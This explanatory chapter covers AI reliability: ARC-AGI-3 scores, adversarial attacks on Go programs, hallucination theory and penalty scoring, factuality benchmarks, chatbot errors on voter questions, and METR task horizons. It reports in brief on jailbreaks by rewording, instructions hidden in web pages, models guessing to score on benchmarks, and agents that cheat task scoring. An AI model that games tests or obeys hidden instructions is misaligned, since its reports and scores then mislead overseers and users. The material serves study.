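| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. At launch, a model that finished only the easy first level of every game at human speed would have scored nearly 7%, and none of the leading models scored close to that. The scores depend on both the levels a model finishes and the number of actions it takes, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% could mean that it failed some levels, or that it finished all of them with about 19% more actions than the baseline.

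In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers software containing knowledge of the test unfair, but accepts general settings that any customer can use, including ones that preserve reasoning. The right-hand column seems fairer for a comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. It also suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra falls short in the standard set-up mainly because it loses its reasoning, since the same model gets everything right when it can keep it.

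Researchers at Duke built a harness, software written for particular games, that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On a different game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The improvement on the first game reflects the researchers' insight into that type of game more than the model's ability to cope with a new game.

### How people do on the same games

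The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that every game had some players who solved it, though many others failed. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants in the human study.

The baseline h is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, excluding those who gave up. A typical person playing all 135 games would therefore score well below 100%, and by this standard the best models probably already outperform most people. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This must refer to the run in which it kept its reasoning, because a model that used so few actions would have scored higher than 62.7%.

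The games may no longer have been unfamiliar to the later models. Opus 5 was the first of them to be developed after the format became public, as The Decoder points out, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games without seeing the private ones. The Decoder also reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, which was a statistical tie with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another that combined rules in a less usual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

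Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on that genre of game, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The pattern also fits the argument by Malarkkan and colleagues that models become robust to the kinds of variation they have trained on. But Witness is a single private benchmark, and the models now leading on ARC-AGI-3 are newer than those in the comparison.

The scores are good evidence that the best models can quickly learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar game, at least when the game follows fixed rules and responds to every move. An airline's customers don't behave that way, so the result may not carry over to customer service. The first version of the test stayed hard for about five years, and the third for less than one. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will require new ideas, which may keep it hard for models for a while.

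### Losing at Go to a weak player

All the scores so far are averages, and an average assumes that nobody is choosing the inputs to make the model fail. An average-case guarantee limits the expected error over a distribution:

average of L(f(x), y) over cases drawn from Q ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the model's response, L is the size of the error and ε (epsilon) is the largest acceptable value. A worst-case guarantee limits the error on every input in some set S:

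L(f(x), y) ≤ ε for every x in S

Suppose a refund agent wrongly pays out on one request in a million, and the airline gets 1,000 requests a day. With ordinary passengers, the error will happen about once every three years. But a fraudster who discovers wording that triggers the error can use it every day. The 3/n rule of thumb doesn't apply here, because it holds only when future cases come from the same distribution as the trials.

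Researchers first studied this problem closely in image recognition. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail, often so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added faint noise to a photograph that a classifier had labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence. The classifier then labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

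Such weaknesses can persist even in systems that far outperform people. The board game Go offers a clean test, because programs have been far better than the best humans for years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, one of the strongest programs. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarding it for winning. When the adversary looked ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. The adversary had access to KataGo's response in any position, but not to the inner workings of its network.

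The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing well above human level. More search helped KataGo only partly, and it still lost 72% of the games when it examined ten million positions per move.

The adversary did not play Go well. It let KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a closed ring, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't treat the ring as in danger until it was too late to save it. The trick is simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, studied it and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play.

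KataGo became superhuman by playing against copies of itself, which seldom build such rings, so it got little practice at judging them. In that respect, its weakness resembles that of the network that sorted stars and moons by position, except that an opponent went looking for KataGo's.

Several of the same researchers tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). The first was one KataGo's developers had already adopted, which was to add examples of the ring attack to its training. The second was repeated rounds in which a new adversary attacked KataGo, which then trained against it. The third was a Go program built with a different type of network. The defended versions of KataGo coped much better with the attacks they had trained on. But the team trained a new adversary against each of the three programs, and these adversaries won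 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

Go programs should be among the easier AI systems to defend, because the rules are fixed, developers can generate as many games as they like, and they know the program will always face an opponent. Language models, by contrast, accept almost any text or picture, and people have found many ways to bypass a model's restrictions by rewording a request, or to hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read. Developers train against known attacks, as KataGo's did, which makes those attacks less likely to work. For a model that accepts free text, it isn't even clear how to specify the set S for a worst-case guarantee, since nobody can list all the ways of phrasing a request.

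The refund agent's owner can still get a more modest worst-case guarantee. If ordinary software blocks every payment above $500 until an employee approves it, no request, however worded, can make the agent send a larger payment on its own.

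## Factual reliability and knowing when not to answer

A payment limit does not stop a refund agent from giving passengers wrong information. If the agent states the wrong deadline for a claim, no simple rule will catch the error, because the sentence looks just like a correct one.

### False, unsupported and invented

The word "hallucination" covers several faults that need different checks. The most obvious is a false statement about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of lead author Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

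A statement can also lack support in a document that the model is supposed to rely on. Suppose an airline tells its agent to use only the fare policy. If the agent adds that passengers may claim for taxis, that statement is unsupported, even if another airline document allows such claims. Conversely, a faithful summary of last year's policy is fully supported but may be false.

Invented sources are false statements that look like evidence. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each produced a plausible title and a year, and none got either right. Two also named Harvard or MIT as his university instead of Carnegie Mellon. Readers can expose an invented source by looking it up, but if they don't, it will make them trust the claim more.

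### From judging a statement to producing one

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two stages. Pre-training gives a model a tendency to produce falsehoods, and the way developers test models afterwards preserves some of that tendency. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version that Nature published in April, keeps the argument and adds experiments.

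The first stage doesn't depend on errors in the training data. Imagine that every training text is true, and that a program has to label statements as valid or invalid. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training texts. The other half are plausible falsehoods, picked at random. Any language model can serve as the labelling program, since it assigns a probability to every text. It accepts a statement whose probability is above a cut-off and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that

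err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the share of false statements in what the model generates.
- err_iiv is the share of statements that it labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that are plausible. The cut-off is 1/|E|.
- δ (delta) compares the model with real text. It is the difference between the total probability that each gives to the statements the model accepts.

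The proof covers both kinds of labelling error. A model that accepts a false statement gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the labelling test, so the model generates the ones it accepts at least twice as often as they appear in the test. A model that rejects a true statement gives it a probability of at most 1/|E|. If δ is small, the rejected statements have about the same total probability under the model as in real text. The valid ones among them have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E| under the model, so the rest of that total belongs to false statements.

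A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training data never mentions the birthday, a model with no other information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half the labelling test wrong. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

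The bound does not rule out an error-free model if δ is large. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but its output would be so unlike real text that δ would be close to 1 and the bound would not imply any errors. Kalai and colleagues also describe a less trivial example, a program that answers from a database and a calculator and otherwise declines. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pre-training, which are trained to match the distribution of real text. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made an earlier version of this argument that left out questions and "I don't know" answers. "Calibrated" in that title refers to the probabilities a model assigns to texts, not to the confidence it states to a user. A model that assigns each date a probability of 1/365 accurately represents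 its lack of information, but if it has to name a date, it will almost always be wrong.

### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed helps predict how often such gaps should arise. If a collection of texts mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday, Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further mentions would concern someone new. Kalai and colleagues build on this method to show that, for facts with no pattern to learn, the hallucination rate after pre-training should be at least about this share.

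The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts some corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here sr is the share of facts seen once, |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is about 19% with a billion examples and about 8% with a million.

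The errors in this result concern birthdays the model has never seen, so the bound would hold even if the model memorised every birthday in its training data. Facts seen only once matter because they indicate how many more are missing from the data, not because models forget them.

The theory fits capital cities well, since they appear in the data many times and models rarely get them wrong. It fits books and articles less well. These also tend to appear several times, on publishers' pages and in other people's references, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible and consistent with a lower bound, but it means that the share of facts seen once explains little about one of the most damaging kinds of hallucination.

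Other errors come from a poor fit between the model and the task. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K), not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the usual marking schemes discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave a little.

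Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the price in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and the Nature version has the right figure.) Answering gains an average of 0.6 points if the model is 90% likely to be right, and 0.2 points if it is 80% likely. At 60%, answering loses an average of 0.6 points, so the model should respond "I don't know."

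The Nature paper tests two small OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The last three rows below show scores for the same answers under different penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score with no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | −4.8 | −56.2 |
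| Score with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives somewhat different figures for the two models, with GPT-5-mini declining 52% of the questions, but the ranking also reverses there when wrong answers are penalized. Neither model does well. With a penalty of 1 point, a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero and beat both.

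Nobody had told the models about these penalties. When the team told them that only right answers counted and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its extra answers were right only about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the questions it had answered voluntarily, which gives a rough idea of how well it had chosen which questions to skip.

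Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four leading models of late 2025. The model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with a penalty of 1 rose from 5 to 28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero is partly a result of the design, because with no penalty the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

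The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise caution, but it is harder to establish whether they are why models guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than its predecessor, so at least one developer has accepted lower accuracy in exchange for more caution. Developers also score models differently. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic subtracts wrong answers from right ones in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report released with the model), while Google used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure when it announced Gemini 3.

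*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and bad incentives without separating the two experimentally. The paper compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model can retrieve answers to hardly any questions of either kind, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain any difference in its behavior.

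### Whether the architecture is to blame

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, continues patterns of words and contains nothing that registers whether a statement is true. It must always produce a next token, so in their view it never chooses between guessing and declining to answer. Where its training data are sparse, it produces something that sounds right. Better marking might change how often it outputs "I don't know", but that phrase would also be a learned pattern.

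As evidence they cite their "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. This shows that an outside check works where somebody has already recorded the relevant facts, but not that the model has no useful signal of its own. GPT-5-mini's results are hard to reconcile with that stronger claim. If its refusals were only a pattern of words, unrelated to what it knew, the questions it skipped should have been about as easy for it as the ones it answered, but they were far harder. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

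A different objection comes from the theory of computation. In 2024 Xu and colleagues proved that no language model can agree with every computable "ground truth" function on every input. The result is correct, but it matters less in practice than it seems to. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch with the true answer, so "I don't know" would presumably count as one too. Kalai and colleagues' database-and-calculator program shows that a system can avoid stating falsehoods even if it can't answer every question, though this doesn't refute the theorem.

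The objection most relevant to current models is that post-training on human feedback can teach a model to endorse a user's mistake, because people who rate answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them. Changing how benchmarks treat "I don't know" wouldn't fix that. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the middle position that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that marking schemes make it worse. This seems about right for models that have to answer every question. If a model may abstain, the limits restrict how much it can answer far more than they determine how often it must be wrong.

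### Calibration error, the Brier score and discrimination

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs a good estimate of its chance of being correct. Researchers usually test this by asking the model for a confidence figure with each answer and comparing the figures with its accuracy.

**Calibration error** measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy, on average. The tester groups the answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. **Discrimination** is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The **Brier score**, which reflects both properties, is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence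 and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

Three hypothetical models each answer the same 70 of 100 questions correctly. They get 54 of the 60 questions that suit them well, but only 16 of the other 40.

| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination | Points at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0 |
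| B | 90% on the 60, 40% on the 40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 36 |
| C | 100% on the 60, 80% on the 40 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.79 | −20 |

Model A is calibrated but has no discrimination, so with a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer it always abstains, which makes it useless. Model B answers the 60 questions it is good at. Model C separates the questions as well as B does, but it is overconfident, so it answers everything and loses points. C's Brier score is slightly worse than A's, but C is easier to repair, because reading its "80%" as 40% would turn it into model B, while relabelling A's confidence levels would not help.

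Calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues argue. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have no calibration error, while one that answered every question correctly with 0% confidence would have the maximum.

Training can damage calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning. Later models were still overconfident when deciding whether to answer. In the February 2026 experiments on SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero when the question stated a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, which is worse than if they had never answered.

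### FACTS and AA-Omniscience

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced four tests from Google. The overall score is the average of the four test scores, and the best model at launch scored 68.8.

| Model | Using a document | Pictures | Memory | Web search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
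| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 51.3 |

The document test requires long answers based only on a supplied text, such as a legal analysis or a medical study. In the picture test, an answer has to include the essential facts and contradict nothing the markers know. One description of a mural included the essential facts but failed because it described the artist's signature as white and on the painting, when the signature was black and below the painting.

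The memory test has 2,104 questions with answers in Wikipedia. Google kept only questions that five open models had all got wrong, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a model errs on ordinary questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers, which people then checked, and it also marked the test. This could favour Google's models, although Cheng and colleagues found the same ranking with a mixed panel of markers.

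The headline figure counts only right answers, so it has the fault that Kalai and colleagues describe. In the detailed results for the memory test, OpenAI's o3 scored 57.0% and GPT-5 scored 55.7%. But o3 declined to answer only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Of the questions each model answered, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises errors. It covers business, law, health, software and other fields. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5. Scores range from −100 to 100. In the October 2026 version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

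Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct answers, at 68%. Its score of 46 implies that about 22% were wrong and that it declined or partly answered only 10%. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. This rate was about 69% for Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, which implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong and left most of the rest unanswered. If each wrong answer subtracted 3 points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

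The hallucination rate is misleading on its own because a model can lower it by refusing to answer. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer nearly everything it didn't know.

Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored just above zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later raised the best score to 33, and GPT-6 Astra then raised it to 44. The October 2026 version removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the current best score of 54 probably understates the progress.

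OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the test's answers are wrong or disputed. That leaves little room under the 5% limit that Hendrycks and colleagues set in their AGI score.

### What web search changes

On FACTS, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with web search. This gap doesn't measure the benefit of search, because the two tests use different questions and the memory test deliberately kept ones that models found hard to recall. Cheng and colleagues give one comparison on the same questions, which required combining two facts. The Gemini models of the time got 30% right without search and 38% with it. The benefit is probably larger for current models, since they are better at searching.

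With search, Gemini 3 Pro still answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined only 4.4%. A model that searches and finds nothing conclusive must still choose between guessing and declining, and ordinary marking still favors guessing. Search also helps only if the model uses the documents faithfully, and on the FACTS document test Gemini 3 Pro failed about three times in ten even when given the right text. Search doesn't help much with errors that don't come from missing information, such as miscounting letters.

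### Voters' questions in October 2026

Election rules are hard for chatbots to get right because the rules differ by state, change between elections and often remain online after they are out of date. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that the consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbots before the US midterms. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

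Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four must have had an average error rate of about 7%. NPR found that Claude's answer to a question about Michigan's fourth congressional district gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

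Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because the testers had partly used an interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the ordinary website in a separate internal study and found similar results. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the figure for Claude is a less certain guide than the others to what voters saw. In its statement, Microsoft didn't dispute the findings and said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

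Other tests found problems on a similar scale. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, found that 6% of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate, another 6% were outdated, and 16% were incomplete or unclear. One model, Muse Spark, twice gave the election date as November 4 instead of November 3. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions, though the answers were more accurate than before.

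None of these figures includes a human comparison, such as the error rate of a county's telephone helpline. But a chatbot can easily send the voter to the state's election office instead of guessing a deadline. That takes the voter a few minutes, while a date that is a week too late can keep them from voting. If losing the vote is 99 times as bad as losing those minutes, the formula puts the threshold for answering at 99%.

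## Reliability over long tasks

An error rate too small to notice when a model answers one question, such as a voter's question about a registration deadline, can keep an agent from finishing a long job. An agent that writes a program or closes a company's monthly accounts may take hundreds of steps, and a single bad one can ruin the result.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and the task succeeds only if every step is right. Then

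P(success) = p^n

This is the formula for pass^k, with steps in place of attempts. An agent with 99% accuracy on each step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete 80% of such tasks, it needs about 99.78% accuracy on each step (0.8^(1/100)).

Rearranging the formula gives the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to a chosen level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

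| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting a model's error rate to a tenth lets it complete tasks ten times as long. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy is a cut of this size, but it would hardly show on a benchmark of single questions.

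The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to repair. Real errors tend to cluster in certain tasks, which raises the share of tasks completed for a given average accuracy. An agent that makes no errors on half of its 100-step tasks, and errs on 2% of the steps in the other half, has an average accuracy of 99% per step. It completes 57% of the tasks, while the formula gives 37%.

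Repairing errors makes a bigger difference. If an agent errs on a share q of its steps and notices and fixes a share r of those errors, the share of steps left wrong is q × (1 − r). With a 1% error rate and 80% of errors repaired, 0.2% of steps stay wrong, and the agent completes 82% of 100-step tasks. That is slightly more than an agent with 99.78% accuracy would complete if it never caught a mistake. Programming suits repair because a failed test or an error message shows that something is wrong. A refund agent that has paid the wrong passenger may get no such signal, and may be unable to recover the money even if it notices.

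An agent can also break correct work by trying to fix it. If the agent in the last example also spoils 0.5% of its steps this way, its success rate on 100-step tasks falls from 82% to about 50%.

### Following a perfect plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well models carry out many steps when they know exactly what to do. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. Each turn, they told the model which words to look up, and it added the numbers to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so almost any failure is a failure of execution.

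Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones made no mistakes on the first turn. This is the effect in the table above. A one-turn test would have rated the models as equal.

The models' accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, contrary to the simple formula. Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text, and part from what the team called self-conditioning, in which a model's past errors make new ones more likely because it is continuing a text that contains them. The team rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. Models made more errors when the record contained more of them.

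Larger models still showed this effect, but training models to reason before answering largely removed it. GPT-5 with reasoning could process more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, though both models are now old.

Self-conditioning matters in tasks where mistakes can be repaired, because an agent that has just made a mistake is less likely to repair it properly. It makes no difference once a single error has ruined the task.

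### METR's time horizon

Steps are hard to count in real work because one agent may write a program in a single action and another in fifty. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing single steps.

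METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which covers mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring.
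3. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR originally put GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as the forum user tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Those two figures imply a b of about 0.81, so the curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance on an eight-hour task.

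A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human testers about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't cover everything a professional does in two hours, because METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

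The success rate is also an average across tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of them, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore reflects both abilities the model lacks and inconsistency on tasks it can sometimes do.

METR's time-horizon estimates are imprecise. In a January 2026 revision, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon to 214 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 117 to 480. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR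 had little evidence of the limit of its ability.

### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve, borrowed from radioactive decay. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, and one failure ends the attempt. If h is again the 50% horizon, then

P(success) = 2^(−t / h)

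Under this model, an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is p^n again, with minutes in place of steps. The model also implies that, for any agent, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon.

METR's figures can be used to test the first ratio. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* puts the 50% horizon at about 16 hours, and *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam, puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours.

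| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 | 93 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours | 4 hours | 0.25 | 5 hours |

All three ratios are below 0.32, so these AI models were less reliable on shorter tasks than Ord's model predicts from their 50% horizons. The figure for Mythos Preview is the weakest evidence, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

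The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon can be low even if the failure rate stays constant during each task. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 30 minutes on one kind of task and eight hours on another. If a test contains equal numbers of both, and each kind follows Ord's model exactly, the combined 50% horizon is about 91 minutes and the 80% horizon about 20, a ratio of 0.22. GPT-5 either succeeded every time or failed every time on many tasks of around two hours, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, Ord's model still helps explain why long tasks are hard, but it is a poor way to convert a published 50% horizon into an 80% one.

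Ord also noticed that the success rate of METR's human testers fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

### What a 99% horizon would take

An airline or a hospital would care more about a 99% horizon than a 50% one, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says an accurate estimate would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that short tasks are harder to design and time. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate at one task length is below 1%.

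Faulty tasks also make high reliability hard to measure, because a perfect agent can't score 99% if even 2% of tasks are impossible to pass. When METR revised its original set of 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed 53 others, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat.

Calculating the 99% horizon from the 50% and 80% horizons is unreliable because the result depends on the curve used. For GPT-5, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the published 50% and 80% figures, gives about 29 seconds. Both curves may be wrong at the 99% level, which is far from most of the data.

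METR expects horizons at higher success levels to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% trends have been much alike. If that is right, a 99% horizon that is 1/69 of the 50% horizon would reach the 50% horizon's current length after about six doublings.

### The November 2026 results

In METR's original trend, for 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. The January revision put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

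The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, and Ord's six doublings would take about 22 months.

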